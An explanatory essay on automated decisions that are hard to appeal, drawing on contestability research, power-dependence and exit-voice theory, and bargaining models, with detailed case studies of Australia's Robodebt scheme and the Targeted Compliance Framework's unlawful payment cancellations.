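# Automated decisions without easy appeal, and how they shift power from users to providers

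## Automated decisions, appeals and bargaining power

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes and that takes effect with little or no human judgement. Welfare agencies use automated decisions to work out who owes money back, ride-hailing companies to suspend drivers, social media companies to close accounts, insurers to refuse cover, and lenders to turn down borrowers. The provider is the body that runs the system and controls the benefit, work, account, cover or credit. The user is the person the decision is about, even if they have never used the software. For example, the users of Robodebt, a scheme that calculated welfare debts by averaging people's income, were the Australians who received its debt notices.

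In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) assume full automation for simplicity, but concede that this is often unrealistic because many fields require a person somewhere in the process. When an official has the final say, the user has to find out both what the software recommended and how the official used it. The official may correct a bad recommendation or carelessly turn a sound one into a bad decision. But if the official approves every recommendation without exercising judgement, the decision is still effectively automated. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data protection law, entitles people subject to such decisions at least to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

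Clerks make mistakes too, but software differs from them in ways that affect appeals. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, points out that software makes identical decisions across thousands of cases, which leaves patterns that someone could check, and that its scores are exact, so a tester could see whether changing an input would have moved a score of 0.73 past a threshold of 0.80. Although nobody can cross-examine software, these properties should make it easier to challenge than a clerk, provided that someone outside the provider is allowed to run the tests.

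### Explanation, recourse and contestability

Suppose a lender's software refuses a woman a loan. The lender may explain that her credit history is too short and her debts are too high for her income. It may also offer recourse, a way to get a better decision next time, by telling her that she would qualify after paying off one of her cards. Neither the explanation nor the recourse helps her much if the debts on her file belong to someone else. She then needs contestability, the ability to challenge a past decision as wrong and have it changed.

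Recourse and contestability start from opposite assumptions about whether the decision was right. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) base the distinction on what the lender is trying to predict, which is whether the borrower would repay. A borrower who seeks recourse accepts that she would have defaulted, and tries to change both that fact and the decision. A borrower who contests the refusal claims that she would have repaid, and wants the decision corrected.

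On Huang and Grote's account, recourse is cooperative because the borrower takes the decision as sound and the advice as honest, while contesting a decision is adversarial. A lender that helps a borrower find its mistake may lose public trust or face a claim for damages, so it may have reason to hide the mistake. The borrower also bears the burden of proof and loses if she cannot produce the evidence.

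Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender by its own standards: wrong information about the borrower, relevant facts that the software never took into account, and conflicting predictions about her from other equally well-supported models. The usual machine-generated explanations are not enough, because even combined with common sense about lending, they can show at most that the model errs for someone roughly like her. Huang and Grote ask for less, a serious possibility of error, but they consider that enough only to start a review.

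Stewart lists five points at which a challenge can fail. The user may not know the reason for the decision (opacity). They may know the reason but have no way to check it, or have evidence but no body to take it to. They may reach a body that applies no clear standard. Or they may win and see nothing change, as when a credit bureau admits an error but doesn't correct the record. Legal duties to explain decisions address only opacity.

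Stewart also collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among the resolved cases, claimants who had some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 out of 109, and claimants who had none succeeded in 1 out of 11. Stewart does not take so wide a gap at face value, because cases that reach a court are not a representative sample. The coding is also a concern. Stewart coded every case alone, and in borderline cases counted claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which people with strong cases can often do without access. Perhaps more instructively, all six claims against online platforms failed despite full access to the evidence, because Section 230, an American statute, shields platforms from liability.

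### Power as dependence

A missing appeal can also affect dealings that never turn into a dispute. To see how, one needs a definition of power, and a useful one comes from sociology. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to talk of powerful people and powerful groups. Power belongs to a relation, so calling someone powerful means little until one adds over whom. Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome, and then equated it with B's dependence on A:

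power of A over B = dependence of B on A

B's dependence on A rises with how much B cares about the goals A controls and falls with how easily B can reach them elsewhere, counting the expense and effort of switching. In one of Emerson's examples, a home builder depends more on a loan agency the more the builder wants the house and the fewer other agencies will lend.

Power in this sense is a potential that exists even where A has made no demand, so a company may have a great deal of power over a driver whose account it has never closed. A and B also depend on each other, and Emerson called the difference between their power a power advantage. Even without software, a ride-hailing company has a large advantage, because it needs drivers but hardly needs any one of them, while a driver with a car loan may need that company for most of the week's income.

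Emerson's paper is not about appeals, but the theory has a natural place for them. If an independent tribunal can order an agency to pay, the claimant has a route to the money that does not run through the agency's goodwill, and so depends on the agency less. An appeal to the provider itself opens no such route, unless some rule binds the provider to act on the result.

The theory also describes four changes that could restore the balance. B can care less about the goal or find another source for it. A can come to want more from the relation. B can also deny A its alternatives, typically by forming a coalition, as drivers do when they refuse work together. Emerson distinguished these changes from what he called cost reduction, in which B comes to mind A's demands less. Cost reduction eases B's discomfort but leaves the imbalance unchanged. A user who has stopped complaining may have done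 this, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that the relation is fair.

In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways a dissatisfied party can respond. Exit is leaving, and voice is complaining to management or some other authority in order to change things. In an article named after the book, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1980) noted that voice normally takes time, effort and perhaps money, and that people hold back in the hope that others will do it for them. Exit can be expensive too, for instance where a firm has paid to teach a supplier its requirements and would have to start again with another.

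Voice is very useful to the provider because it gives details of what went wrong. A customer who leaves silently provides no such information, and the provider may not even notice the departure. For example, if unhappy customers of two equally bad providers keep switching between them, each provider gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones.

Complaints differ, though, in whether they oblige anyone to act. Frey and Schneider (2020), in *Effective Voice*, distinguish effective voice, which binds an organisation through a transparent process, from affective voice, which expresses a view and hopes to persuade. Online platforms offer plenty of affective voice, since anyone can post an angry message. An appeal form that staff are free to ignore is also affective voice. Exit, too, is harder online than it looks, because users can leave a group with one click, but leaving the platform means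 losing touch with everyone who stays on it.

A credible threat to leave makes voice more effective, because the provider could lose something by not listening. In Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, exit is costly, and an organisation's leaders may prevent it by choosing a suitable policy. The capacity for voice is also costly, but it earns members a share of the surplus from preventing exit. Each side's expected share depends partly on what it would have without the other.

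### Splitting a surplus

In an invented example, a driver and a company together produce 1,000 a week. If they part, the driver can earn 400 elsewhere and the company can make 100 without the driver. These amounts are their outside options, and the surplus is the extra 500 they produce by working together. A common assumption in bargaining theory is that each side gets its outside option plus half the surplus, so the driver gets 400 + 250 = 650 and the company gets 100 + 250 = 350.

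Suppose the company acquires software that can close the driver's account at any moment, including during an argument about pay. A closure would leave a fraud marker that rival firms can see and no appeal can clear. With that marker, the driver could earn only 100 elsewhere. The surplus grows to 1,000 − 100 − 100 = 800, and the driver's share becomes 100 + 400 = 500. The driver loses 150 a week to the company, even though the software has not closed the account, the driver works the same hours, and the two still produce 1,000.

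Written generally:

user's share = (total + user's outside option − provider's outside option) ÷ 2

A fall of 300 in the user's outside option therefore reduces the user's share by 150. Compensation has a stronger effect for the same amount of money. If the company in the original example had to pay the driver 50 a week if they parted, the driver's outside option would rise to 450 and the company's would fall to 50. The driver's share would rise from 650 to 700, a gain of the full 50, even though the company never made a payment.

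The example assumes negotiation, but most users never bargain. A driver accepts the terms in the app or does not drive. If the company simply sets the terms, it has to offer only a little more than the driver could get elsewhere, which is about 400 before the unappealable cut-off and about 100 after it. The driver then loses 300 instead of 150, so the outside option matters more without negotiation.

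Other omitted factors weaken the result. A company that offers every driver the same terms cannot hold each one to the worst terms they would accept, because it would lose those with better alternatives. Minimum pay laws limit how bad the terms can get. Drivers who have never heard of the fraud marker will not lower their demands because of it, at least until someone they know gets one.

A welfare agency is a different case, because the law fixes the payment and nobody bargains over shares. But how much a claimant will put up with to keep the payment can change, including how many old documents they will hunt for and whether they will pay a debt they believe is wrong.

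### When an appeal is worth making

An appeal that exists on paper protects nobody's outside option if people do not use it. A user who thinks only of the money will appeal if

chance of success × amount at stake > cost of appealing

If a user wrongly receives a demand for 500 and has a 50% chance of getting it cancelled, an appeal is worth 250 on average. The user is better off paying if finding the payslips, taking time off work and waiting on the phone cost the equivalent of 300. At that cost, appealing makes sense only if the chance of success exceeds 60%.

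Being right helps users only as far as it raises their chance of winning an appeal, and it raises that chance less when the decision is opaque. Someone who does not know how the software calculated the figure of 500 cannot tell which payslip would refute it. The provider also influences how hard it is to appeal, because it usually designs the forms and sets the deadlines.

Small errors spread over many people are the least likely to be challenged. Ten people with the same wrong debt together have 5,000 at stake, so a joint case with a 50% chance of success would be worth bringing if it cost less than 2,500. Yet each would prefer the other nine to do the work, the same free-riding that Hirschman described in public affairs.

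People do not always calculate this way. Hirschman, thinking of the American protests of 1970, added that voice can stop being a chore and become something people value for its own sake. Some users will spend 300 fighting a wrong demand for 500 on principle, while others do not have 300 to spend, however likely they are to win.

A provider that considers only its own money may have no reason to prevent errors if few people appeal. Suppose its software issues 1,000 wrong debts of 500 each, and checks costing 100,000 would prevent them all. With the checks, the provider collects nothing on these debts and loses 100,000. Without them, it keeps 250,000 even if every recipient appeals and half win. So if losing an appeal only means cancelling the debt, the provider will never buy the checks. Now suppose each appeal, won or lost, also costs it 1,000 in staff time and legal fees. If all 1,000 recipients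 appeal and half win, the provider loses 750,000 without the checks, so it buys them. If only 20 appeal and half win, it gains 475,000 without them, so the errors continue. A provider that receives few appeals also knows less about its errors, since appeals are one of the main ways to find out which rules cause them, and managers can easily mistake a lack of appeals for accuracy.

The difficulty of appealing affects which errors a provider tolerates. Freiesleben and colleagues describe lending software that approves applicants whose estimated probability of repaying exceeds a threshold the lender chooses. A higher threshold means fewer bad loans but more refusals of people who would have repaid. The lender bears the loss on every bad loan. A wrongful refusal costs it some business, which it may never notice, and whatever the refused person can win by complaining. If refused people seldom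 complain, the lender has reason to set the threshold higher than it otherwise would. This is only a tendency, because auditors, newspapers and rival lenders can supply some of the pressure that complaints would have.

### Performative power

Sums like these need figures that outsiders rarely have, above all what each side would be left with on its own. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, offer a measure of a firm's influence that does without them. A firm's performative power is the largest average change in participants' data that the firm could cause by changing its algorithm:

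P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σ E[ dist( z(u), z(u, f) ) ]

Here U is the set of participants, |U| is their number, and F is the set of changes the firm could make. Participant u's data, such as hours worked, videos watched or details on an application form, are z(u) at present and z(u, f) if the firm makes change f. The function dist measures how far apart these two sets of data are, E takes the average over chance, and Σ adds up the results for all participants. "Sup", short for supremum, picks out the change with the largest effect. Measuring the effect of any single change therefore gives an investigator a lower limit for P, without the need to know prices or define the market's boundaries.

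Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) estimates how much of a site's search traffic Google can influence. It starts from online experiments in which consistently ranking a site lower distorted traffic at the top search position by as much as 66%. It then assumes that 80% of the site's search visitors come from Google and that the site ranks in the top two for 70% of those visits, and it reduces the effect by a fifth to be cautious. The resulting estimate is about 30%. Most of the inputs are assumptions, but an investigator could replace them with data.

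Alternatives reduce this kind of power, and Hardt and colleagues show why with a model in which people alter their data, at some cost, to get a favourable decision. Nobody will go to more trouble than the service is worth to them over and above their best alternative. If the service is worth 1,000 and the alternative 400, a participant will bear a cost of up to 600; if the alternative falls to 100, up to 900. For a monopolist the limit is

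P ≤ 2LΔ

where Δ is that excess value and L converts cost into distance in the data. (The 2 is there because people may already have moved as far as Δ allows in one direction, and could then move as far in the other.) When the alternative is as good as the service, Δ is zero and so is the firm's power.

Competition has an even stronger effect in the model. If two firms offer perfect substitutes and people always choose the better deal, a firm that demanded more of its applicants would lose them all to its rival, so neither has any performative power in equilibrium. The same happens in Bertrand competition, where two sellers of an identical good are enough to drive the price down to cost. But the result depends on people being able to switch freely, and firms that collude regain a monopolist's power. A borrower whose refusals follow them from lender to lender has much less freedom to switch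 than the model assumes.

Personalisation raises performative power. People are at different distances from the threshold set by a single rule, so a firm using one cannot get the most out of everyone at once. A firm that can fit a rule to each person can get the most out of each. Uniform terms gave the driver in the surplus example some protection, and software makes it easy to replace such terms with individual ones.

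Performative power is not quite the same as bargaining power. A company that can get drivers to accept more trips by altering a score has both. But a claimant whose debt an agency has calculated from last year's income cannot change that income. If investigators measure only behaviour, the agency's performative power may look negligible, even though the claimant needs the agency's money to pay the rent. The effect reappears if they also measure how much money the claimant ends up with.

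### Harm and bargaining power

Hardt and colleagues caution that "harm and power are two distinct normative concepts", and that inferring one from the other takes further argument. Automated decisions can harm people without shifting bargaining power from users to providers, and the reverse is also possible. If an insurer's software wrongly refuses a claim but the insurer pays it, with interest, after one phone call, the patient has been harmed briefly but has lost no bargaining power. The driver in the surplus example, by contrast, lost 150 a week to software that had made no mistake about them, so greater accuracy would not have recovered any of the money.

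Showing that automated decisions harm users takes different evidence from showing that they shift power to providers. Harm can be measured by counting wrong decisions and adding up the damage they caused. Power has shifted if users have worse alternatives than before, must now prove what the provider once had to prove, or accept terms they would earlier have refused. This is harder to document because power can go unused for years, and people who expect no hearing leave little record of what they would have asked for. It also requires a comparison, either with the same relationship before the provider automated its decisions or with a similar provider whose appeals work, because many of these relationships were unequal long before automation.

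## Robodebt: welfare debts calculated by income averaging

Australia's Robodebt scheme allows a before-and-after comparison, because the government had spent more than a decade looking for the same overpayments by hand before it automated the search. The Department of Human Services, which ran the welfare agency Centrelink, used software to compare people's tax records with the earnings they had declared while on benefits. When the two differed and the person could not explain why, the department demanded money back, often from people who owed nothing. The scheme ran from 2015 to 2020. The government then refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled a further A$1.75 billion in debts.

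Much of what the public knows about the scheme comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which could compel witnesses and documents. The figures above come from the inquiry's overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* on the law blog barnoldlaw (2023).

### From tax record to debt notice

The department renamed and adjusted the scheme several times, but the basic process had six steps.

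1. Employers reported to the tax office what they had paid each worker, and over what period. They did not have to be more exact about the period than naming the tax year.
2. Software compared that total with the earnings the person had declared to Centrelink.
3. If the two differed, the department wrote to the person and directed them to a website to confirm or correct the employer's figure. Correcting it often meant finding payslips that were up to five years old.
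4. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the software divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the employer's period, often all 26 in the year.
5. Wherever this average exceeded what a person could earn before losing benefit, the software recorded an overpayment. The department issued a debt notice, to which it could add a 10% penalty.
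6. The department recovered the money from the person's current benefits or through a repayment plan. It sent debt collectors after people who did not respond, and could take their tax refunds.

The fourth step caught people who had done nothing wrong and cooperated fully. Someone who logged on and saw the right employer and the right annual total would naturally confirm them. The Royal Commission found that the department did not warn people that it would then average the total and might raise a debt.

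Under the old system, staff used the same tax data only as a lead. They picked out about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They checked each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required employers to supply detailed pay records. From September 2016, the department sent about 20,000 letters a week, starting with a list of 866,857 discrepancies from three past tax years. At that rate it could write to everyone on the list in 43 weeks, whereas staff would have needed 43 years to investigate all the discrepancies under the old system.

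### A debt produced by averaging

Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight, so that people get help in the fortnights when they are out of work. In a simplified version of the rule, the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13, truthfully declaring that she has no earnings. She is entitled to the full A$550 she receives in each of those 13 fortnights.

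Her employer reports A$26,000 for the whole tax year, and the software does the following sum:

average earnings = 26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

supposed overpayment = 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450 a fortnight

supposed debt = 13 × 450 = A$5,850

With the penalty, she has to pay A$6,435. If the employer had given the exact dates of the job, the software would have assigned all her earnings to the fortnights when she worked and calculated no debt.

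If a man earns the same A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights but hides his pay and claims the full benefit in those fortnights, he owes 13 × 550 = A$7,150, because at that income he is entitled to nothing. The software again calculates a debt of A$5,850, because his annual total is the same as the woman's. The calculation that gave her a false debt understates his by A$1,300.

Averaging does little harm to people who earn the same amount all year. It is unreliable for casual workers and students, who are also likely to need benefits for part of a year. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar who examined averaging for the Royal Commission, wrote in Austaxpolicy that it is a particular problem for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide, so a single tax year can mix months of study with months of full-time work.

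It is hard to say how many of the discrepancies reflected real overpayments. *Robo-Debt Illegality* (Carney, 2018) states that only 7% of them led to debts under the old system. But staff investigated only about 20,000 of some 300,000 discrepancies a year, or just under 7%, so the figure does not show that everyone else owed nothing. Staff also chose the cases most likely to involve overpayments. The Royal Commission thought that these had probably yielded most of the recoverable money, which suggests that the new scheme was mostly used to look for the smaller amount that remained.

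### Who had to find the payslips

Before Robodebt, the department had to obtain evidence of what a person had earned before it could claim a debt. Robodebt put the burden of proof on the recipient, who had to disprove the averaged figure or pay. The department had a legal power to demand records from employers, while the recipient could only ask for them. Some employers had gone out of business or would not help. Some recipients had left on bad terms, or did not want a former boss to know that they had been on benefits. The department's website had said that people needed to keep payslips for only six months.

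The change mattered most for people who did not respond at all. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of the people the department wrote to made contact. If 100 people who owed nothing, like the woman in the example, responded at the same rate, 60 would stay silent. All 60 would get a debt if they had to prove they owed nothing, but none would if the department had to prove its case. Many people who stayed silent never saw the letter, because the department had sent it to an old address or to an online account they had stopped checking when they stopped claiming. By 27 January 2017, according to the department's figures, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, which was 76% of everyone who had been through the online system.

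The department also made responding harder than necessary. It deliberately left its compliance division's phone number out of the letters so that people would have to use the website, which sometimes crashed or lost details of income they had already declared. The debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the amount. Complicated software was not the reason, since the calculation was simple enough for most recipients to check with a calculator.

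A Senate committee that examined the scheme in 2017 found that the department had a fundamental conflict of interest, because it recouped more money when people found it harder to prove their income. This does not show that officials made the process difficult in order to collect false debts. For example, they left out the phone number to save on staff.

The Royal Commission had no doubt that some people paid money they did not owe because they were in no position, practically or psychologically, to show that the debt was wrong. Their legal entitlement was the same as under manual checks, but they had to do more work to keep it. Even someone who had left the benefit system for a job years earlier could lose a tax refund.

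### Appeals that changed one case at a time

A recipient who disputed a debt could ask the department for an internal review, and then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could set the decision aside. Few went to the tribunal at first. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, it had received 106 applications about the online scheme by 28 February 2017, or about one for every 940 people who had an averaged debt a month earlier. Some of the others were probably still waiting for an internal review. The Royal Commission also thought the department's paperwork made it virtually impossible to work out what there was to appeal against.

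People who reached the tribunal usually did well. Its president, Kyrou (2024), reported in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that between 2016 and 2022 its first tier made 431 decisions questioning the use of averaging and about 114 accepting it. In the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023), Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal for almost 40 years, gives a lower figure of 220 rulings that invalidated the scheme's debts. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions, because many of the 431 decisions found only that the department's figure was inaccurate in that case.

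Carney made one of the clearest rulings himself, in March 2017. Before the hearing, he put specific legal questions to the department and invited it to attend. It did not attend, and its written submission did not address whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaging was unlawful and that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. The department corrected that recipient's case and did not challenge the ruling, but it kept averaging other recipients' income.

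It could do this because the tribunal held first-tier hearings in private and did not publish the decisions. The next recipient had no way of knowing that others had won with the same argument, and the department did not mention the earlier rulings to the tribunal in later cases. An appeal by the department to the second tier would usually have led to a published decision. According to The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023), Carney testified that in his experience the department "rapidly appealed" rulings that threatened a major policy. The department never appealed a ruling against Robodebt. Kyrou quotes a May 2018 recommendation not to challenge one of the decisions because this would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole approach.

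The American legal scholar Marc Galanter had described this kind of behaviour in a 1974 article, *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*. He distinguished repeat players, who fight many similar cases, from one-shotters, who go to court once or rarely. A one-shotter cares about the result of the case, but a repeat player also cares about the rule it produces, and can accept losing or settling to avoid a bad one. It can save its efforts for cases likely to produce a good rule.

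Accepting these losses cost the department little. The eventual refunds averaged just under A$2,000 a person. If the 431 adverse decisions had concerned debts of that size, giving up all of them would have cost about A$850,000. People with large debts were probably more likely to appeal, but even at A$10,000 each the total would have been A$4.3 million. A public ruling against averaging would have put at risk all of the roughly A$2.5 billion that the government later refunded or cancelled. Recipients who had won had nothing left to appeal, and a precedent would have helped only other people. For a time, the only case to reach the second tier was brought by a recipient. Austaxpolicy reports that Centrelink had accepted a ruling that it must find this recipient's actual fortnightly earnings, but the recipient still thought the resulting figures were too high.

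Galanter's theory explains why the department gave in to the people who appealed, but not how it could ignore what the tribunal had said. The law required the secretary of the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, but the Royal Commission found that nobody had told the secretary about them. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official in charge of internal reviews admitted she had not read a 2017 ruling against the scheme. Recipients had to appeal to her unit before they could go to the tribunal.

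The department offered two justifications. The first was that its lawyers had found no errors of law in the adverse decisions, and so no ground for a challenge. But a party could go to the second tier simply because it was unhappy with the result, and if the decisions really contained no legal errors, the department should have stopped averaging. The department also pointed out that not every tribunal member had rejected averaging. The 114 decisions show that members did disagree, but settling such disagreements was one of the second tier's purposes.

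Complaints to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, made matters worse for recipients. In April 2017 the Ombudsman criticised many practical features of the scheme but concluded that its rules accurately reflected the law. The department's own staff had edited the report extensively, and ministers cited it against critics for years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman during that investigation.

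### How the scheme ended

By August 2018 the Department of Social Services had a draft opinion from an outside law firm that averaging was not permissible, but it never asked for a final version. In 2019 two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, took their cases to the Federal Court with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. Government lawyers advised in Masterton's case that there was no legal basis for the debt. The department decided to recalculate her debt as zero, hoping this would end the case, rather than defend averaging and obtain a ruling.

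This time it also asked the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, for an opinion. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged data could not establish a debt without evidence that the person's income had been steady over exactly the period the employer had reported. The government settled with Amato that November and accepted a court declaration to the same effect. On 19 November, shortly before the settlement became formal, the responsible minister announced that the department would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone.

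A class action began on the same day. Galanter had argued that one-shotters can gain some of a repeat player's advantages by organising, for example through a class action. The government could no longer end the matter by cancelling a single debt. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose on the claim that it had unjustly enriched itself. The government then announced the refunds and cancellations. It settled the class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start, and members received about A$112 million in 2022 on top of their refunds.

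That settlement came before the Royal Commission, which sat in 2022 and 2023 and uncovered evidence that the recipients' lawyers had not had. In September 2024 the recipients appealed against the settlement, and the government agreed to a second one, known as the Knox class action. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026. The government will pay A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million to run the payments. SBS puts the number of registered claimants at about 125,000, or an average of about A$3,800 each in compensation. As of October 2026, the law firm in charge expected to make fixed payments by March 2027, while people who had chosen an individual assessment would wait until at least mid-2028. Caulfield (2026), in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over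 payout*, reported in August that the company that financed the case had appealed over its payout.

Carney (2026), in *Australian Social Services Scandals*, doubts that legal redress can do much about injustices on this scale and has more hope for measures outside the law. Robodebt gives that view mixed support. Hundreds of successful appeals changed nothing for anyone else, and compensation is arriving up to a decade after the debts. However, only the threat of a public judgment stopped the scheme, although the press, welfare groups and a Senate committee had all condemned it by 2017.

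### What has changed since

The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations. Several aim to stop agencies from ignoring tribunal decisions, while others concern automation and old debts. The Australian Government last published a full list of their status in November 2024, in its *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update*. Some later steps appear in the Australian Public Service Commission's *Enhanced oversight of the APS* and the Administrative Review Council's *Social security inquiry Issues Paper*.

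| Recommendation | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| Publish first-tier decisions with significant legal or policy implications | In force since October 2024 |
| Bring back the Administrative Review Council, an expert body that watches over the appeal system | Done; at work since 2025 |
| Tell the secretary of the Department of Social Services about significant rulings | Implemented by November 2024 |
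| Tell senior officers of both agencies about significant rulings | Unfinished in November 2024 |
| Oblige agencies to assist the Ombudsman, and strengthen the Ombudsman's power to obtain information | In force since February 2025 |
| Create a common legal framework for automated decisions | Unfinished in November 2024 |
| Set up or empower a body to audit automated decisions | Unfinished in November 2024 |
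| Restore a six-year limit on recovering welfare debts | Accepted in principle; unfinished in November 2024 |

The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal on 14 October 2024. While the bill to create it was still before parliament, Kyrou was confident that the new tribunal's powers would have exposed Robodebt by March 2017. Its president could have sent the next averaging case to a senior panel, and other members would have had to consider the panel's published ruling. But Kyrou conceded that the department could have avoided such a ruling by offering to settle, the tactic Galanter described.

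Parliament then changed the bill to keep two tiers for welfare cases, and the recipient is still usually the only party who takes part in the first. The law also restricts access to the senior panel in these cases, and the Administrative Review Council is examining whether the restriction should remain. *Meeting of ARC 25 May 2026* (2026) records that the council was still finalising its position on how agencies should carry out tribunal decisions. So the department can no longer count on important rulings staying secret, but it is less clear what forces it to apply them to people who never appealed.

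### Bad law, politics and software

One could object that none of this was the software's fault. Department staff had sometimes used averaging before Robodebt, often after the recipient agreed that it reflected their real income. In 2014, the government's own lawyers warned that using it more widely might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet left out averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a second official had intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing that proposal. It cleared the other four people it investigated, including former prime minister Scott Morrison. Ministers wanted savings and had promised to be tough on welfare cheats. In the report's preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes wrote that preventing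 another such scheme would depend on the will of the government of the day.

The best evidence for this objection is that the department ran a version of the scheme by hand in 2015. Staff raised debts from the tax data whenever people failed to respond, as the software did later. Clerks can also apply an unlawful rule, and their letters are no easier to answer than automated ones.

Automation was part of what made Robodebt attractive to the government. The package of measures was expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it from income matching, and the Royal Commission considered it critical to those savings that the process run online with almost no staff. Automation also made it worthwhile to pursue large numbers of people whose cases would never have justified a clerk's time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a discrepancy has a 10% chance of revealing a real debt of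 A$1,000. Pursuing it would recover A$100 on average, which would justify sending a A$5 letter but not spending A$400 on an investigation. And once the agency treats a failure to reply as proof of a debt, the letter can bring in money even if the person owes nothing.

Automation also removed the person who might have noticed an error. An officer reading a student's file can see that the student probably did not work the same hours in term time and over the summer, and can phone to ask. The software had some rules for unusual circumstances, but otherwise applied the average to everyone whose explanation the department lacked or rejected. When staff checked each file, a mistaken assumption could still do damage, but only as fast as they could work and only if none of them questioned it.

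The savings were much smaller than promised. The website worked so badly that the department had to hire many temporary staff to deal with enquiries. By September 2019 it had spent A$606 million to recover A$785 million, most of which it later had to give back. The department had already sent the letters by the time these costs became clear.

A different automated system could have looked for overpayments without doing this harm. Software that compared each fortnight's declared earnings with the person's actual pay would have found no debt in the woman's case and the full A$7,150 in the man's. Even with the cruder annual data, the department could have sent its 20,000 letters a week and, as it used to, treated the unanswered ones as discrepancies it had not yet investigated.

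## Aged care and job-seeker payments in Australia: officials who could not override the software

Robodebt removed the officer who might have noticed an error, while two other Australian systems kept a person in the process but left them unable to change the result. The Targeted Compliance Framework penalises unemployed people who miss appointments or fail to look for work. From 2022 the law allowed officials to spare someone the harshest penalty, but the software imposed it anyway. The Integrated Assessment Tool sets how much home care an older person can get. It launched with an override function, but the government told assessors not to use it to change anyone's level of ongoing home care.

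### From a missed appointment to a cancelled payment

Australians on unemployment benefits have to search for jobs, attend appointments and complete other tasks. Private job agencies set most of these tasks under government contracts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how missing them can end a person's benefit. Each failure without a valid reason can earn a demerit. After the third demerit, the job agency checks whether the tasks are within the person's abilities. After the fifth, Services Australia, which pays the benefits, makes its own check. If both decide they are, the person enters the Penalty Zone, where the first failure costs one week's payment and the second costs two. A third failure cancels the payment, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again. At the standard rates in the report, four weeks without benefits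 costs roughly A$1,400 to A$1,700.

Until April 2022, an official considering a third failure had to decide only whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the person had none, under the law the official "must" impose the penalty. The official recorded the failure, and the software cancelled the payment at once. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate. The government's notes on the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later that day. That person may have no reasonable excuse and still not deserve to lose a month's income.

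Nobody updated the software, so it kept cancelling payments as soon as an official recorded a failure, without officials considering whether cancellation was appropriate. Between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, it unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people. The head of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which is responsible for the framework, then paused the cancellations. Another 45 people lost payments after the pause because the software was also cancelling payments under a different section of the law.

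The department told the Ombudsman that the amendment was meant to reflect existing practice, so it had not planned any changes. Its policy staff thought its lawyers knew how the software worked, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording required. The Ombudsman replied that Parliament had created a broad discretion, whatever the department had intended. Robodebt had depended on officials keeping quiet about their legal doubts, but here a misunderstanding between two teams was enough to deprive people of a legal protection for more than two years.

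Some of the 964 people whose payments were unlawfully cancelled might still have lost them if a careful official had decided their cases. Nobody can say how many, because nobody considered their circumstances. The Ombudsman later reported that 24% of them had at least one recorded vulnerability, such as homelessness, mental illness or poor literacy. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with an average of 16% of people using the employment service.

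### Compensation that depended on old records

By 1 December 2025, the employment department had recommended immediate compensation for 651 of the 964 people, and 604 of them had received a total of A$872,964. The average payment was A$1,445, about the four weeks of benefits a person loses after a cancellation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), which gives these figures, recommends that the department consider the total effect of its error, including non-financial losses. Repaying missed benefits does little for someone who lost their home because they could not pay the rent.

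The other 313 people could ask for their cases to be reconsidered if they supplied more information, but only 54 had done so. The Ombudsman found the process neither fair nor reasonable, because job seekers had to go to great lengths to retrieve old records when the department had made the error. Robodebt had likewise put the burden of proof on the people least able to meet it.

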